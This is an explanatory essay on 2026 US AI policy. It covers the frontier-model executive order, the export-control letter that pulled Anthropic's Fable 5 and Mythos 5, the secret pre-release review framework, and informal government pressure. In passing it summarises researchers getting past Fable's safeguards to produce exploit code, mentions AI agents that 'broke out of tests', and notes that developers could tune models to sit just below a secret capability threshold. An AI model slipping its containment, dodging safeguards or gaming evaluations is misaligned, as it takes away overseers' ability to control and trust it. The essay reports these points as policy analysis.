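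### Critics of the word "deregulation"

Alondra Nelson, who was acting head of the White House science office under President Biden, calls Trump's AI policy "one of the most interventionist approaches to technology governance" in a generation (*The mirage of AI deregulation*, 2026).

Nelson accepts that the administration has repealed AI rules. It has also reined in agencies that used to look into false claims about AI or discriminatory hiring software. But officials now buy shares in companies, control exports, decide which foreign researchers get visas and choose which research to fund. Nelson calls this a "rearrangement" of regulation.

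A week after the article appeared, Nelson said in a public discussion that the main problem was accountability (transcribed in Data & Society's *One Year Later*, 2026). An agency that writes a rule normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and defend the result in court, while officials who demand a golden share in a company do none of this.

Chen makes a similar argument in *The Big AI State*, but concentrates on money and markets. One example is a programme Trump created in July 2025 to sell American AI abroad. Companies put together packages that run from chips to finished applications, and the Commerce Department picks some for "priority access" to federal loans, guarantees and insurance. The administration has also told agencies to excuse more data centres from environmental review. Chen counts this deregulation as industrial policy because its purpose is to build up a particular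 industry.

Nelson and Chen agree that the government has not stepped back and that Trump's officials decide too much on their own. Chen disagrees with critics who want the state to do less, such as Senator Rand Paul, who called the Intel stake "a step towards socialism". Chen says the demand should "not be to retreat from state power, but to redirect it", for example by using public shares to give workers a say in companies. Nelson concedes that less government may sometimes be better but thinks "we always want accountable government", so a libertarian could accept most of Nelson's argument while rejecting Chen's.

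In January, Chen saw little sign that the administration wanted to use its shares to change how companies behave, which was a fair reading of the Intel deal. Five months later, officials used export law rather than shares to change how AI companies behaved.

### What happened in June 2026

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited leading AI executives to see Trump sign an order on frontier models in late May, then abruptly postponed the signing. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with others, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final order allowed 30 days, as the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains.

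Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave officials 60 days to devise a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

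The order lets developers choose whether to take part. Those that do can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and then help officials pick "trusted partners" who also get early access. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' early access can last before a public release.

The order's review section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the order left agencies their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

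On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few organizations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. The US government had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for the company. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company could not screen users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

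The order would have disrupted Anthropic even if it had no foreign customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad, though some will since have become citizens.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on an AI model. The Biden administration had published a general rule on exporting the weights of advanced models in January 2025, but Trump's Commerce Department said that May it would not enforce the rule. The department dropped a written rule and a year later exercised similar control by letter, which is the pattern Nelson describes.

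On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said officials had requested this, and that it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". Officials would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

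The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The model came back the next day. Although no statute or published rule required it, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give officials early access to its most important new models, tell them quickly about serious misuse, and supply staff and computing power for joint research.

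### Was the danger real?

The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable, or get round its safeguards. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) similarly presents the June 2 order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep the American lead in AI.

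The concern about Fable came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the test, every model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

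Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Officials could also have reasonably worried that a trick that gets past the safeguards on an easy task might work on a hard one that only Mythos can do, and the test doesn't address that possibility. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a method that worked so broadly. The government's letter contained no evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell who was right.

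Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or had become extreme about national security. He called the order "simply cartoonish", since the administration that issued it was willing to sell advanced chips to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The security researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy for Anthropic because the company had itself told the public how dangerous Mythos was.

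The delay of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were not acting only on a grudge against Anthropic. But they gave Anthropic an order and only made a request to OpenAI. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable from the market voluntarily. If those requests came before June 12, other companies had good reason to think that refusing a request would lead to an order.

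For a few weeks, then, the United States had something close to de facto licensing, in which companies need permission in practice to release a model, even though no law requires it. The administration's June 2 order created no licence, but officials decided who could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### A review framework that the public can't read

The voluntary review was supposed to formalize this relationship. An official said the government had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

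The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued to get it (Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group called the framework part of a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In mid-September the government released 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little of the framework, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

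On October 30, the government refused to release another 30 records, despite a September agreement with the group (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). One is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Officials cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal or privileged discussions. The framework was still secret in early November.

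Some of this secrecy makes sense. If the government published its test of cyberattack skills, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But it wouldn't help anyone cheat if the government explained how it chooses trusted partners, how long they have a model to themselves and which law allows the arrangement. Protect Democracy had also asked for documents on the partners and the legal authority.

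### Why a request can be hard to refuse

President Kennedy had no power to set the price of steel. When U.S. Steel raised its prices by $6 a ton in April 1962, the Pentagon moved orders to companies that had not raised theirs, and the Justice Department began an antitrust investigation. Inland Steel's refusal to raise its prices also put pressure on U.S. Steel, which withdrew the increase within three days.

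Leading AI developers depend on the government in more ways than U.S. Steel did. The government can restrict their exports, buys their models, and may become a shareholder. Anthropic also planned to sell shares to the public, after private investors valued it at $965 billion. Bove notes that investors might be wary of a company whose models the government could turn off at any time.

Suppose officials ask a company to delay a model for a month, which would cost it $100 million. If it refuses, there is a 10% chance that they will respond with an export order or cancelled contracts that cost it $2 billion. The expected cost of refusing is

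0.10 × $2 billion = $200 million

The company therefore agrees to wait, although nobody has threatened it. It would refuse only if it thought the chance of retaliation was below 5%. Officials can raise that estimate by retaliating against anyone even once. On June 26, OpenAI had more reason to fear an order than it had two weeks earlier, though it may also have shared the government's concerns.

A company that sells nothing to the government and has few foreign customers might lose only $500 million. Its expected cost of refusing is $50 million, so it releases the model. Informal pressure works best on the companies with the most to lose, which aren't necessarily those with the most dangerous models.

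American courts recognize that a government request can be a threat. In the 1950s, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The commission had no power to ban a book, but one distributor stopped selling the listed titles. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court held that this amounted to unconstitutional censorship. The ruling protects speech, and courts haven't settled how far it covers AI models. Publishers brought the case because the distributor had complied. An AI company that complies will rarely sue either, so a judge may never examine the request.

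### Would a statute do better?

The order to Anthropic had a legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress gave the executive branch broad power over exports. That law largely lets officials decide when an AI model is too dangerous to export. The FRONTIER Act would instead set conditions that officials must meet before they halt a model.

| | A statute such as the FRONTIER Act | Official discretion in 2026 |
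|---|---|---|
| Notice | Companies can read the thresholds and duties before they build a model | The test for covered models is secret, and the order to Anthropic took effect at once |
| Reasons | Officials must find an imminent catastrophic risk and defend that finding if the company asks for a hearing | The letter to Anthropic gave no details |
| Equal treatment | The same duties apply to every company above a threshold | Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request |
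| Court review | Usually available | Narrow for export orders, and unlikely for requests |
| Speed | Slow to pass, but officials can then act quickly | Anthropic withdrew its models three days after releasing them |

Keeping a review framework secret makes it harder to treat companies equally. Large companies had seen the framework by September, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A company that knows how its models will be reviewed can plan a release accordingly. Statutes can also favour some companies, but they are public, so rivals can read them and object.

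The 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual requirements of public comment and court review. A company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution, but the case may take years. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 over a rule that required a licence to publish encryption software. An appeals court panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed the rules before those judges reached a decision.

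Courts sometimes move much faster. LawAI notes that on March 26 a judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, 17 days after the company sued. Even at that speed, a ruling would have been of little use against the export order, which lasted 18 days.

Speed is the best argument for discretion. If Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable attack power grids, waiting for Congress would have been absurd. Officials can also correct their own mistakes quickly, as they arguably did on June 30. But a statute can also give them emergency powers, as the FRONTIER Act would. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

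A statute protects companies and the public only if someone outside the agency applying it can enforce its limits. China reviews chatbots before their public release under published rules, and Graylin and Rosenwasser note that each product must display its filing number. In that respect the Chinese system is more open than the American framework. But a Chinese company can hardly expect a court to overrule the authorities on political content.

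### Does everything count as regulation?

Counting tax breaks, purchases and polite requests as regulation would make the word useless, because every government would then regulate every industry. Thomas Dye's definition of policy has the same problem, because it includes whatever governments choose not to do. The objection to such a broad use of "regulation" partly applies to Nelson, since an abstract of Nelson's article describes Trump's policy as "hyper-regulation". But in the discussion with Chen, Nelson conceded that these tools are not regulation in the textbook sense.

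One way to tell whether a government is regulating a company is to look at what the company loses by refusing. A company that turns down a tax break pays the normal tax, and one that turns down a government contract loses that sale. Neither is worse off than if the government had made no offer, so these are better described as subsidy and procurement than as regulation. But a company that refuses a request and then loses the right to serve its foreign customers is worse off than before, so the government has regulated it, even if the request was polite.

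The order to Anthropic was plainly regulation, because the company would have broken the law by ignoring it. The request to OpenAI is borderline, since nobody outside the government knows what would have happened if the company had refused. Letting companies deduct the cost of servers immediately isn't regulation.

This test needs a baseline, and existing law works well enough here, since companies make their plans around it.

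Most of Nelson's argument still holds under this narrower definition. A government can repeal reporting duties and still decide who may use a particular model, so "deregulation" is a misleading name for the whole policy. But the argument doesn't show that total regulation has risen under Trump. Showing that would require weighing a few weeks of control over three or four models against the permanent rules he removed, and there is no obvious way to do so.

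### How the government's roles affect one another

Government purchases can make oversight easier, because companies that want the government as a customer have a reason to cooperate with it. In August 2026, after AI agents had broken out of tests, large technology companies offered the White House ideas for safety measures, partly to keep their federal contracts (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The resulting measures may still be weak, because companies will suggest ones they can easily accept. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

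Export controls can undermine export promotion. Trump's 2025 programme encourages foreign governments to build on American AI, but the June 2026 order showed them that Washington could cut off access overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe how competitors took advantage. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that customers can run on their own machines, and promoted it as access without borders. A Japanese laboratory advertised a model "without the risk of export controls".

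The order gave foreign customers a new reason to consider Chinese models, which were already gaining users. It can't have caused Z.ai to develop its model, because that must have taken months. Better coordination between agencies might not have prevented the order's effect on customers, because the Commerce Department both imposes the export controls and chooses which American AI packages to promote abroad.
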